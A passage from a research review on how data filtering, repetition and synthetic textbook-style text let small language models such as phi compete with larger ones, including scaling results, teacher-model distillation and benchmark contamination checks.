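where τ is the number of repetitions that halves it. On first reading, b was −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth on first reading. The best share to keep therefore rose with training, from 10% below 100 million pairs to 20% up to 350 million and 30% beyond that. The model stayed the same size in the main experiments, so longer training alone can reverse the ranking of filters. Training CLIP also involves comparing each image with many captions, and repetition may affect language models differently.

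For language models, the cost of repetition depends on size. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* compares repeated text with the same amount of fresh text and finds that the increase in loss, in bits per byte, is about

0.02 × z^1.07, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / distinct tokens.

The penalty for eight passes through a billion tokens was therefore about 0.011 bits per byte at 80 million parameters and 0.048 at 320 million. For a fixed amount of distinct text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It hardly changed when the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to model size.

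*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds a different trend, in which the best number of repetitions for scarce specialist text rises moderately with model size. One possible reason is that the study fixes the share of distinct specialist text rather than the amount, so its larger models may have been trained on more of this text.

Too much repetition can also do harm, which the 2023 formula does not allow for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a 150-million-parameter model on only 75 million tokens. Its loss on new text was lowest after 16 passes and then rose. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones delayed the minimum to the 28th pass and lowered it from 4.02 to 3.84. A little noise makes memorization harder, which may be why some of the random junk in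 the Common Crawl experiment did no harm. Better training methods could therefore make strict filters useful for longer.

### When repeated good text wins

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, reached a more favorable conclusion about filtering. They compared ten passes through DCLM-Baseline with one pass through RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. The repeated text gave better scores on 22 tasks at several compute budgets, provided that they raised the weight decay. In the largest runs, with 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion tokens, ten passes scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. Repetition still lowered the score, since a single pass through ten times as much DCLM-Baseline scored 55.0.

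This doesn't contradict the results on raw text. By the repetition formula, ten passes through the same text help about as much as one pass through 7.8 times as much new text, so filtered text should win even if it is only 1.3 times as useful per token. The larger collection also got only one pass, and RefinedWeb is itself heavily filtered. Fang and colleagues expected that if text became much scarcer than compute, a few passes through RefinedWeb would probably beat many passes through DCLM-Baseline. The choice of test may matter too, since Fang and colleagues compared benchmark scores while Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss. Mohri and colleagues also checked three benchmarks and found roughly the same pattern as for loss, though with a lot of noise.

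Fang and colleagues also found that models with more training tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-Baseline more times before RefinedWeb matched it, which favors selection for small models with long training runs. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared two German-language models. A 350-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of filtered, repeated text gave better answers after fine-tuning than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of random web text. The smaller model used about 70% of the compute, but it trained on twice as many tokens, so selection may not explain all of its advantage.

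Developers can combine strictly filtered text with ordinary text instead of choosing between them. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed scarce text from the top of a quality ranking with plentiful ordinary text. The top 5% worked best until about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10% overtook it. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10%, compared with 2.80 with the top 1%. In their experiments with several kinds of scarce text, the best number of times to repeat it reached 15 to 20, because the ordinary text kept adding new material. Larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones.

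In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 850-million-parameter models with different amounts of repetition. A model that saw the best 5% of its text about 16 times did worse in the end than one that saw it about 10 times. They then fitted a scaling law that accounts for both quality and repetition, and used it to choose a mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. This mixture took half of its tokens from the best 5% of the pool and nearly all the rest from the next 15%, and it beat four others. Fairly strict selection therefore looked best at that size, even after allowing for repetition.

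### How near is the reversal?

Mohri and colleagues used their crossing points to estimate the training budget at which all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool would become better than RefinedWeb. They fitted one curve for models trained on 600 tokens per parameter and another for models that make four passes through the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

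This implies enormous models. At 600 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10³⁰ operations corresponds to about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the pool. If training is limited to four passes, the same budget corresponds to more than 170 trillion parameters. The estimate also extrapolates from results on at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large. The two fits agree with each other and have an R² above 0.99, but both use the same crossing points, some of which are themselves extrapolations. The fits also cover only one filter, a fairly loose one. A somewhat looser filter could overtake a strict one long before raw text overtakes both.

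Mohri and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. They weighted all documents equally, showed them in no special order, and did no further training after pre-training. They also used no synthetic text. If synthetic text works like extra high-quality text, it would postpone the point at which raw text works better. If low-quality text helps mainly by discouraging memorization, synthetic text might be better than raw text outright. Large samples of the web also contain more duplicate pages than small ones, but the researchers don't expect that to change the conclusion.

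Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) later addressed the first limit in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, which studied mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their parameters for each token. At 80 million active parameters, repeating the same text began to harm them after four passes, compared with about eight for dense models. The harm depended on the total number of parameters rather than the number in use. One pass through unfiltered text also gave better results than 32 passes through DCLM-Baseline, though Jha and colleagues think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably work better than either. Strict filtering may therefore stop helping sooner for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models with the same number of active parameters.

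The original comparison may have underestimated how well filtered text can perform. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated text works best with smaller batches than usual, but Mohri and colleagues used the same batch size, about 524,000 tokens, in every run. The filtered sets were repeated the most, so they might have gained the most from smaller batches.

Developers still filter web text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw web pages. Beam's developers found that standard filters removed a lot of good technical text, so they wrote separate filters for mathematics, code, science and other material. Some of the apparent benefit of raw text may come from such mistakes, which a better filter could avoid. Gao (2021) had earlier found, in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, that aggressive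 filtering lowered a GPT-like model's scores on many tasks. Gao suspected that a very strict filter picks text that scores well on a rough measure of quality without being better.

### What carries over to larger models

Selection helps most when a model has little capacity or little training compute. In the 670-million-token experiment, no model trained on filtered text matched the best 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text. So with a fixed supply of text and enough compute, filtering could not replace parameters at that size, though it helped the smallest model throughout.

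Most developers of small models are far from that situation. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model could train on 15 trillion tokens in no more than four passes. That would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a millionth of the estimated compute at which raw text beats RefinedWeb.

Even if selection lets a 1-billion-parameter model match one with 2 billion, that is weak evidence that it would let a 500-billion-parameter model match one with a trillion. Larger models have more capacity to spare for irrelevant text, and each repetition of the data harms their performance more. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes 20 trillion tokens, more than five passes through DCLM-Baseline.

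## Do small models trained on textbook-like text replace larger models or borrow from them?

When good text runs short, a developer can have a language model write more. The best-known small models trained on such text are Microsoft's phi models, a series that began in 2023. The models that wrote the text were often much larger, so some of the small models' ability may be borrowed from them, even though people often cite phi as proof that better data can replace parameters.

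### What made phi-1 good at programming

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python programs. It was trained on only about 7 billion tokens, of which around 6 billion were code selected from public sources and slightly under 1 billion were programming textbooks written by GPT-3.5. It was then fine-tuned on another 180 million tokens of exercises, also written by GPT-3.5.

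HumanEval, the main test, has 164 problems that each describe a short function for the model to write. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of them at the first attempt. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 33.6%, and PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion, solved 35.9%. GPT-4 was well ahead at 67%.

To select the code, Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge how educational about 100,000 samples were for a beginning programmer. They then trained a classifier to predict these judgments and applied it to a pool of over 35 billion tokens. Much of the pool, such as lists of settings or fragments that depend on other files, was of little use to a beginner.

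They also trained smaller models, with 350 million parameters, which let us separate the effect of data selection from that of synthetic text. The token counts below are calculated from the number of training steps.

| Training text | Tokens processed | HumanEval score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered code | 200 billion | 12.19% | 20 |
| Filtered code | 75 billion | 17.68% | 29 |
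| Filtered code and textbooks | 75 billion | 20.12% | 33 |
| The same, then fine-tuning on exercises | up to 3 billion more | 45% | 74 |

The second row is good evidence for data selection. The model trained on filtered code solved nine more problems than the one trained on unfiltered code, with well under half the training. The model trained on unfiltered code had stopped improving, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

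CodeGen-Mono, an earlier family of code models, allows a rough estimate of the saving in parameters. It scored 12.8% on HumanEval with 350 million parameters and 29.3% with 16.1 billion. Interpolating between these scores suggests that the model trained on filtered code performs like a CodeGen-Mono model with about 1.1 billion parameters, around three times its actual size. The estimate rests on only two CodeGen-Mono models, which were trained on different data from the filtered-code model, and each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points.

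Most of phi-1's improvement on HumanEval came from the exercises. At 350 million parameters, data selection added 5.5 points, the textbooks 2.4 and the exercises about 25. At 1.3 billion parameters, the exercises raised the score from 29% to 50.6%. Each exercise described a function for the model to complete, as HumanEval problems do. The next section considers whether some exercises resembled the test problems too closely.

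Even without the exercises, the 1.3-billion-parameter model roughly matched the 16.1-billion-parameter CodeGen model. But the two models also differed in nearly everything besides size, and GPT-3.5 had written part of the smaller model's training text.

### From programming to general ability

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, applied the same approach to common sense reasoning. They generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on 20,000 chosen topics. They then trained phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on this text and phi-1's data, and reported that it performed about as well as models five times its size.

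They also trained two variants with the same design. One used only filtered text, mostly a selected 15% of the RefinedWeb collection, and the other used a mixture of filtered and synthetic text. The averages in the table are calculated from the report's individual scores on its five common sense benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW | 1.3 billion | All of RefinedWeb | 51.2% |
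| Phi-1.5-web-only | 1.3 billion | Filtered web text and code | 52.9% |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | Almost entirely synthetic text | 64.4% |
| Phi-1.5-web | 1.3 billion | Filtered and synthetic text | 64.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 7 billion | Mostly web text | 57.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | Mostly web text | 62.9% |

Selection added 1.7 points, about a quarter of the gap between the two Falcon models. Synthetic text added another 11.5 points and put the small model ahead of both larger ones. So on these tests, the claim that the small model matches one five times larger depends almost entirely on synthetic text. The difference was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Phi-1.5 solved 40.2% of them by writing short programs, while the web-only variant solved fewer than 3%.

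The comparison with larger models did not hold the number of training tokens fixed, which put the small model at a disadvantage. Phi-1.5 processed 150 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for the original Llama 7B, and its training used about 1/36 of the compute, not counting the compute used to write the text. Its advantage did not extend to MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge and where it scored 37.6% to Llama 2 7B's 45.3%.

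Later phi models were larger and trained for much longer. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) plots the series against Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The Llama models all trained on the same data, but phi's data changed between generations, so the phi curve reflects changes in both size and data. The report also describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the same data as a smaller phi model. Scores on some benchmarks improved much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. The developers thought this might mean that the 14-billion-parameter model needed a different mixture of text.

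Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it performs about as well as models with 70 billion. It was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens, or 700 for every parameter, followed by extensive further training. If phi-4 replaces a model five times its size, it does so through a combination of better text, very long training and better fine-tuning methods, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

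### Trillions of rewritten tokens

Writing textbooks from scratch requires a model that already knows the subject. Many developers, including DatologyAI, have instead turned to rephrasing existing web pages.

*BeyondWeb* compares DatologyAI's data with Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts that the model Mixtral 8x7B wrote from prompts based on web pages. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% Cosmopedia and 60% RedPajama scored 58.6%, while DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.8%. Both processed 180 billion tokens, so the saving in parameters did not come from longer training. However, DatologyAI also started from better web pages, and Cosmopedia was so small that training the larger model took almost three passes through it. Both training sets contained synthetic text, so the comparison is between two ways of producing it rather than between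 synthetic text and data selection.

By 2026, developers were using synthetic text to train large models as well as small ones. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI prepared the data and generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text and 800 billion of code. If large models benefit from synthetic text too, a small model trained on it has to compete with large models trained on the same kind of text. Sirovatka and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the synthetic text, so their results don't show how much larger the model would have to be to perform as well without it.

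*It's All Training* (2026), published in September by the company Pleias and several universities, describes models trained only on synthetic text. Their training set, SYNTH, has nearly 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. To make it, the developers had a frontier model write examples, then used these to fine-tune two smaller helper models. One helper wrote questions about passages from the articles, and the other wrote reasoning and answers. The helpers covered each passage about a hundred times, varying the language, style and difficulty.

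The developers used equal compute to train otherwise identical models of about 600 million parameters on SYNTH, on Wikipedia itself and on a collection of educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the others on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. This is a controlled test of data, but at a single model size. The results also depend on how the models answer, since the two comparison models had only brief training in the answer format and did no better than guessing on MMLU.

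*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from various collections and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. Training on SYNTH gave an average of 10.0 points, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. The tests presented worked examples and did not require the model to pick a lettered option, which probably suits models trained on web text. The training runs were also short.

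SYNTH's strongest result against larger models concerned facts. When the models were asked about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles, the articles supported the 600-million-parameter SYNTH model's statements 41.7% of the time, compared with 29.5% for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. But SYNTH's developers had chosen those articles as training material. A larger SYNTH model declined to answer 67% of the time when asked about subjects outside the collection, compared with 20% for subjects inside it. The small model's advantage here seems to come from concentrating its training on a limited set of facts, much as in the experiments on capacity described earlier.

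### The objection that a larger model did the work

Training a small model on textbooks written by a larger one is close to distillation, except that the small model is trained only on the finished text, not on the probabilities the larger model gave to each possible word. The small model still picks up the larger model's knowledge and style from that text. If this explains the small model's success, that success doesn't show that large models are unnecessary, because someone had to train one to write the textbooks.

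Microsoft's own researchers accept much of this for the earlier phi models. In *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Abdin, Eldan and colleagues write that those models "largely distill the capabilities of a teacher model (specifically GPT-4)". They argue that phi-4 is different because it does better than GPT-4 on questions about science and mathematics. That shows that a student model can surpass its teacher in some subjects, but not that phi-4 gained nothing from GPT-4. The data came from procedures in which models revised their own work, so the text may have been better than what GPT-4 would write in a single attempt. Phi-4's later training may also account for some of its advantage.

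The objection applies much less to selecting data than to writing it. GPT-4 judged about 100,000 code samples for phi-1. Even if each judgment carried several bits, they would total less than a million bits, while phi-1 could store about 2.6 billion by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter. The judgments could therefore direct the model toward useful code, but they could not contain much of GPT-4's knowledge of programming. Far more programming knowledge could fit in a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises.

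Rephrasing lies somewhere in between. The facts mostly come from the original page, but the model rewriting it can correct mistakes, explain a step the page left out or add something it learned in training. Researchers have tested how much this matters by changing which model does the rewriting.

### Does a better writer produce a better student?

If a small model mainly absorbs its teacher's knowledge, a more capable teacher should produce better training text. When the teacher is rephrasing existing text, greater capability improves the results only up to a point.

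DatologyAI had models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters rephrase the same web text, then trained a 1-billion-parameter student on each version. The students scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, compared with 45.5% without rephrasing. The company also tried four rephrasing models from different families. These models' average benchmark scores ranged from 59.6% to 66.6%, but their students all scored between 48.9% and 49.9%, and the highest-scoring student was trained on text from the lowest-scoring model.

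In another of the company's tests, a student model scored 47.1% with Cosmopedia's textbooks mixed into its training data and 46.7% with plain summaries of ordinary web pages mixed in instead. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries. A summary should add little to the original page, so much of the textbooks' benefit may come from presenting information more compactly rather than from knowledge added by the model that wrote them.

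Niklaus and colleagues varied the size of both the writer and the student. The writers, all from Google's Gemma 3 family, turned web pages into math problems with solutions. They trained each student on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half ordinary text from the educational part of FineWeb. The table shows the students' average scores in points.

| Student's parameters | 270-million writer | 1-billion writer | 4-billion writer | 12-billion writer | 27-billion writer |
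|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 11.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.8 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.4 | 16.9 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The smallest model used to write training text was clearly worse than the others, but increasing the writer's size beyond a billion parameters did not consistently help. A writer can therefore be much smaller than the student model trained on its text and still do about as well as a writer with 27 billion parameters. This is hard to explain if the student is mainly copying a stronger model's abilities.

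Results for different writers of similar size support the same conclusion. Students trained on text by SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 16.6 points, compared with 14.5 for those trained on text by a Qwen 3 model of the same size. Yet when Niklaus and colleagues checked 1,000 mathematical problems from each model, all of Qwen's had a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete one. Qwen's text was more repetitive. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the same word. Variety seems to have mattered more than following instructions correctly.

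However, a small writer can be trained on far more text than its student. According to *It's All Training*, the 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 was trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 190 times as many as the students in this experiment. Tutorials generated by this model also gave a 1.2-billion-parameter student a better score than DCLM did. The student may therefore have benefited from the writer's longer training, even though the writer had fewer parameters. Training the writer and student on the same amount of text would better test whether rephrasing helps by itself.

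These results also can't be applied to every kind of synthetic text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* that an 8-billion-parameter writer consistently produced better rephrased text than a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter writer did no better. In the Hugging Face experiments, a complicated prompt with instructions to plan before rewriting worked better with a 4-billion-parameter writer than with a 1-billion-parameter one. All of these tests started from existing pages, whereas the textbooks and exercises for the early phi models came largely from the writer's own knowledge. Evidence that a weak writer can rephrase well therefore does little to answer the objection for the early phi models.

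### How many parameters can rephrasing save?

The table of writers and students also allows a rough comparison of model sizes. A 1.2-billion-parameter model trained only on the educational FineWeb text scored 11.8 points. The 500-million-parameter student, trained on the same number of tokens from the same source pages, scored 12.1 when a 1-billion-parameter writer had rephrased half the text. Repeated runs differed by up to about half a point, so this is best treated as a tie. The student matched the larger model with about 58% fewer parameters, and the writer was also smaller than that model.

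The saving is smaller against a stronger baseline, the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM, which scored 13.8. Interpolating between the 500-million and 1.2-billion-parameter students puts that score at about 780 million parameters, so better text would reduce model size by a factor of 1.5. That estimate uses the best of the five writers and would be slightly lower with most of the others.

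Some of the gain also comes from the format of the text. Turning pages into tables with questions improved the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by almost 19 points over DCLM, while the score on HellaSwag fell from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn that matching a benchmark's format is different from general quality. DatologyAI tested format separately by raising the share of ordinary conversational web text from under 4% to 50%. The average score rose by only 0.9 points, so format alone probably doesn't explain the much larger gains from rephrasing.

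### How much synthetic text to use

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of synthetic text and unfiltered web text. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote the synthetic text, which included rephrased web pages and new textbooks on topics taken from the web.

In long training runs, models with 1 billion parameters reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster on a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text than on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%.

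These speedups reduce the tokens and compute needed to train a model of a fixed size. Kang and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to each mixture, and nearly all those with synthetic text had a lower E, the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data. If this is right, synthetic text can lower the limit on a small model's loss as well as help it approach that limit sooner. But E is extrapolated from models with at most 3 billion parameters. The web text was also unfiltered, so ordinary cleaning might have had part of the same effect.

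With training fixed at 50 billion tokens, the advantage of including textbooks appeared to shrink as models grew, and larger models did better with a lower share of rephrased text. The reduction in model size that synthetic text allows at 1 billion parameters may therefore be a poor guide to what it allows at 100 billion.

Niklaus and colleagues found that a higher share of synthetic text, between 60% and 80%, worked best. Models trained only on synthetic mathematical problems scored 15.2 points, compared with 13.8 for DCLM and 12.3 for synthetic tutorials alone. The studies probably differ mostly because they measured success differently. Kang and colleagues measured loss on human-written text, which rewards a model for predicting the full variety of human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, many of which reward a model for answering questions.

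Rewriting the same pages repeatedly also has diminishing returns. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, found that synthetic documents resemble one another more than web pages do, which makes it harder to select the useful ones. Most of the selection methods described earlier score each document separately, so they can choose many redundant documents. Jiao and Xiong instead measured how much groups of documents improved a 400-million-parameter model. Training on the best groups raised its scores on open-ended tasks by a relative 16.9%, compared with 6.3% when they scored documents separately. The two approaches did about equally well on multiple-choice tasks.

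### Paying for the teacher once

A developer who wants a cheap model may not care whether its ability came from a larger one. Using textbooks written by GPT models did not make Phi-1.5 more expensive to run. Once the text exists, its owner can use it for many training runs, and others can too if the owner publishes it.

Writing the text can still take more compute than training the small model. Per parameter, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as writing one. If the model that writes the text is three times as large as the small model, writing a token takes about as much compute as training the small model on it once. If the two models have 70 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, writing takes about 19 times as much compute as one pass of training. Reading the source text adds somewhat more.

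The evidence for using small models to write training text matters in practice because they need far less computing. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 processors. REWIRE, an earlier project that used a 70-billion-parameter model, needed about 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens.

Writing synthetic training text adds a smaller share of compute when the model trained on it is large. Training Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula, counting only the active parameters. If a model with 8 billion parameters had written all 8 trillion synthetic tokens, that would have increased the total by about a tenth.

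## Does the smaller model match the larger one in general or only on chosen tasks?

Most claims that a small model matches a larger one rest on average benchmark scores, and the match may not hold outside those benchmarks. On one data pool, for instance, BETR lost its whole advantage over unfiltered text when tested on 39 benchmarks it had not targeted. Even on a single benchmark, two models with equal scores can differ in ability if only the small one was trained on similar questions.

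### What quality filters favor

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that training a model on web pages that a classifier picked for their similarity to a reference set of good text often makes the model worse, rather than better, at predicting that text. The researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on pages selected with five reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier ARC science questions. But as filtering got stricter, loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose, except when the reference set was ARC-Easy itself. With two of the sets, strict filters left the model worse at predicting the reference text than no filter did.

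The cause is what the classifier measures. Its score rises with the ratio

r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_pool(x),

where p_ref(x) and p_pool(x) are the probabilities of document x in the reference set and in the pool. Suppose that news explainers make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the pool, while exam questions make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the pool. The ratio is 2 for the explainers and 10 for the exam questions. A strict filter keeps only the exam questions, although explainers are ten times as common in the reference set.

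To check this explanation, the researchers divided one reference set into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions on the highest-scoring group but made them much worse on the lowest-scoring group. The highest-scoring text was also the most similar to the benchmark questions. CRISP instead tries to reproduce the mix of the reference set. When the reference was a broad collection of instructions and answers, CRISP gave a lower loss on that collection than the classifier did, but lower benchmark accuracy.

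The researchers argue that the low-scoring part of a reference set is probably its worst part, because it resembles ordinary web pages. If so, a model loses little by not learning it well. But they also conclude that this kind of filter mainly aligns a model with common benchmarks. A small model trained on filtered text could therefore match a larger one on science questions and still be worse at predicting many other kinds of good writing. The experiments measured this difference only as loss, so they don't show which practical abilities would suffer.

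Filters for educational value also respond to writing style, which a developer may not intend. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. Average scores from three classifiers that rate pages from 0 to 5 rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. The new style alone moved roughly 5% to 7% of pages past a typical cutoff, depending on the classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat this as a flaw, but DatologyAI found that models learn more from rephrased pages, so some of the increase may be justified.

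The subject of a page also affected its score. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu gave science some of its highest scores, so filtering at the usual cutoff over-represents some subjects. A small model trained on the filtered data will look better on a science exam than on a test of material the filter discards.

### Two training sets with different strengths

Training sets can give models different strengths even when nobody has chosen the sets to suit a benchmark. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained the same models separately on the 1911 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica and on BabyLM 2026, a mixture that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. They took equal amounts of text from each, either 10 million or 37 million words.

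BLiMP tests grammar by checking whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair, and guessing scores 50%. In Entity Tracking, the model reads a description of objects moving between boxes and has to give the final arrangement, and guessing scores 20%. In 20 comparisons between models of the same design, training on BabyLM gave the better grammar score every time, while training on Britannica gave the better tracking score 18 times.

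The table shows some of the models trained on 10 million words. The distilled ones also learned from the predictions of larger models trained on the same collection.

| Training text | Parameters | Distilled | Grammar | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 58 million | No | 69.9% | 23.1% |
| BabyLM | 58 million | Yes | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Britannica | 58 million | No | 63.0% | 26.1% |
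| Britannica | 58 million | Yes | 64.7% | 37.1% |
| Britannica | 705 million | No | 62.4% | 36.5% |

A 58-million-parameter model trained on BabyLM beats a Britannica model 12 times its size on grammar but trails it by 13 points on entity tracking. With so little text, extra parameters barely helped, and the small Britannica model did slightly better at grammar than the large one, so the grammar result doesn't show that training on BabyLM is equivalent to making the model 12 times larger.

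The grammar result is more reliable than the tracking result. BabyLM's text splits into more tokens, so Vaira and colleagues also limited the BabyLM models to the same number of training steps as the Britannica models, and the grammar result persisted. Many of the tracking scores are near or below chance, and they varied a lot between training runs. In a second run without distillation, the 58-million-parameter BabyLM model led on tracking by 6.5 points. Vaira and colleagues suggest that long articles on one subject may help a model keep track of things, whereas half of the documents in BabyLM have five words or fewer. With only two collections, they couldn't test that explanation.

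### Leaked test questions

Benchmarks are public, so copies of their questions can end up in training text, a problem known as contamination. A filter that favors text like the benchmark questions would also favor leaked copies of them. If a small model was trained on the answers and a larger one wasn't, equal scores are weak evidence that the two are equally capable.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested for this by hiring people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, without help from language models. The new test, GSM1k, was about as hard as the old one. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five were right 22% of the time, barely more than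 the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Phi-2, a later and larger model than phi-1.5, scored 6% lower on the new problems. It still solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Contamination therefore inflated the small model's score on this kind of arithmetic, but it can't explain why the small model matched a much larger one.

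Leaked questions probably don't explain all the drops either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops did not assign the old questions an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained models on similar problems or kept whichever version scored best on the benchmark.

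### How phi-1's developers checked for contamination

Fine-tuning on exercises written by GPT-3.5 added about 22 points to phi-1's HumanEval score, so Gunasekar and colleagues checked whether the exercises contained test problems. Only four HumanEval problems shared a run of 13 words with any exercise, and all four matches turned out to be coincidences. Because an exercise can ask for nearly the same program in different words, they also compared the meaning and structure of the code, removed exercises that resembled test problems, and fine-tuned the model again.

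The table divides HumanEval's 164 problems by whether the original exercises included a close match, using the strictest and the loosest definition of a match. "Retrained" is phi-1 after fine-tuning without the matching exercises. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters, was tested with a prompt that improved its score.

| HumanEval problems | Number | Phi-1 | Retrained | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
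| Close match, strict definition | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| No close match, strict definition | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Close match, loose definition | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| No close match, loose definition | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |

Gunasekar and colleagues removed about 40% of the exercises under the loose definition. The retrained model still scored 45.1% overall, compared with 41.5% for StarCoder. They take this as proof that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance.

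The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because phi-1's lead over StarCoder came entirely from problems that resembled its training exercises. On the others, the original phi-1 solved one or two fewer problems than StarCoder. StarCoder is 12 times larger, so this near tie is still evidence that better data can replace parameters.

A separate team also wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, compared with 51% and 34% on HumanEval without the special prompt. The two tests are not directly comparable because GPT-4 gave credit for partly correct answers, but the smaller model again lost nearly all of its lead and still matched the larger one.

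### Practicing for the test

Testing models on new questions doesn't correct for one model having had more practice at the task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls such practice "training on the test task". The term covers any use of knowledge about a test when preparing a model, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training text. Unlike training on the test's own questions, this breaks no rules, but it can make one family of models look more capable than another when the main difference is practice.

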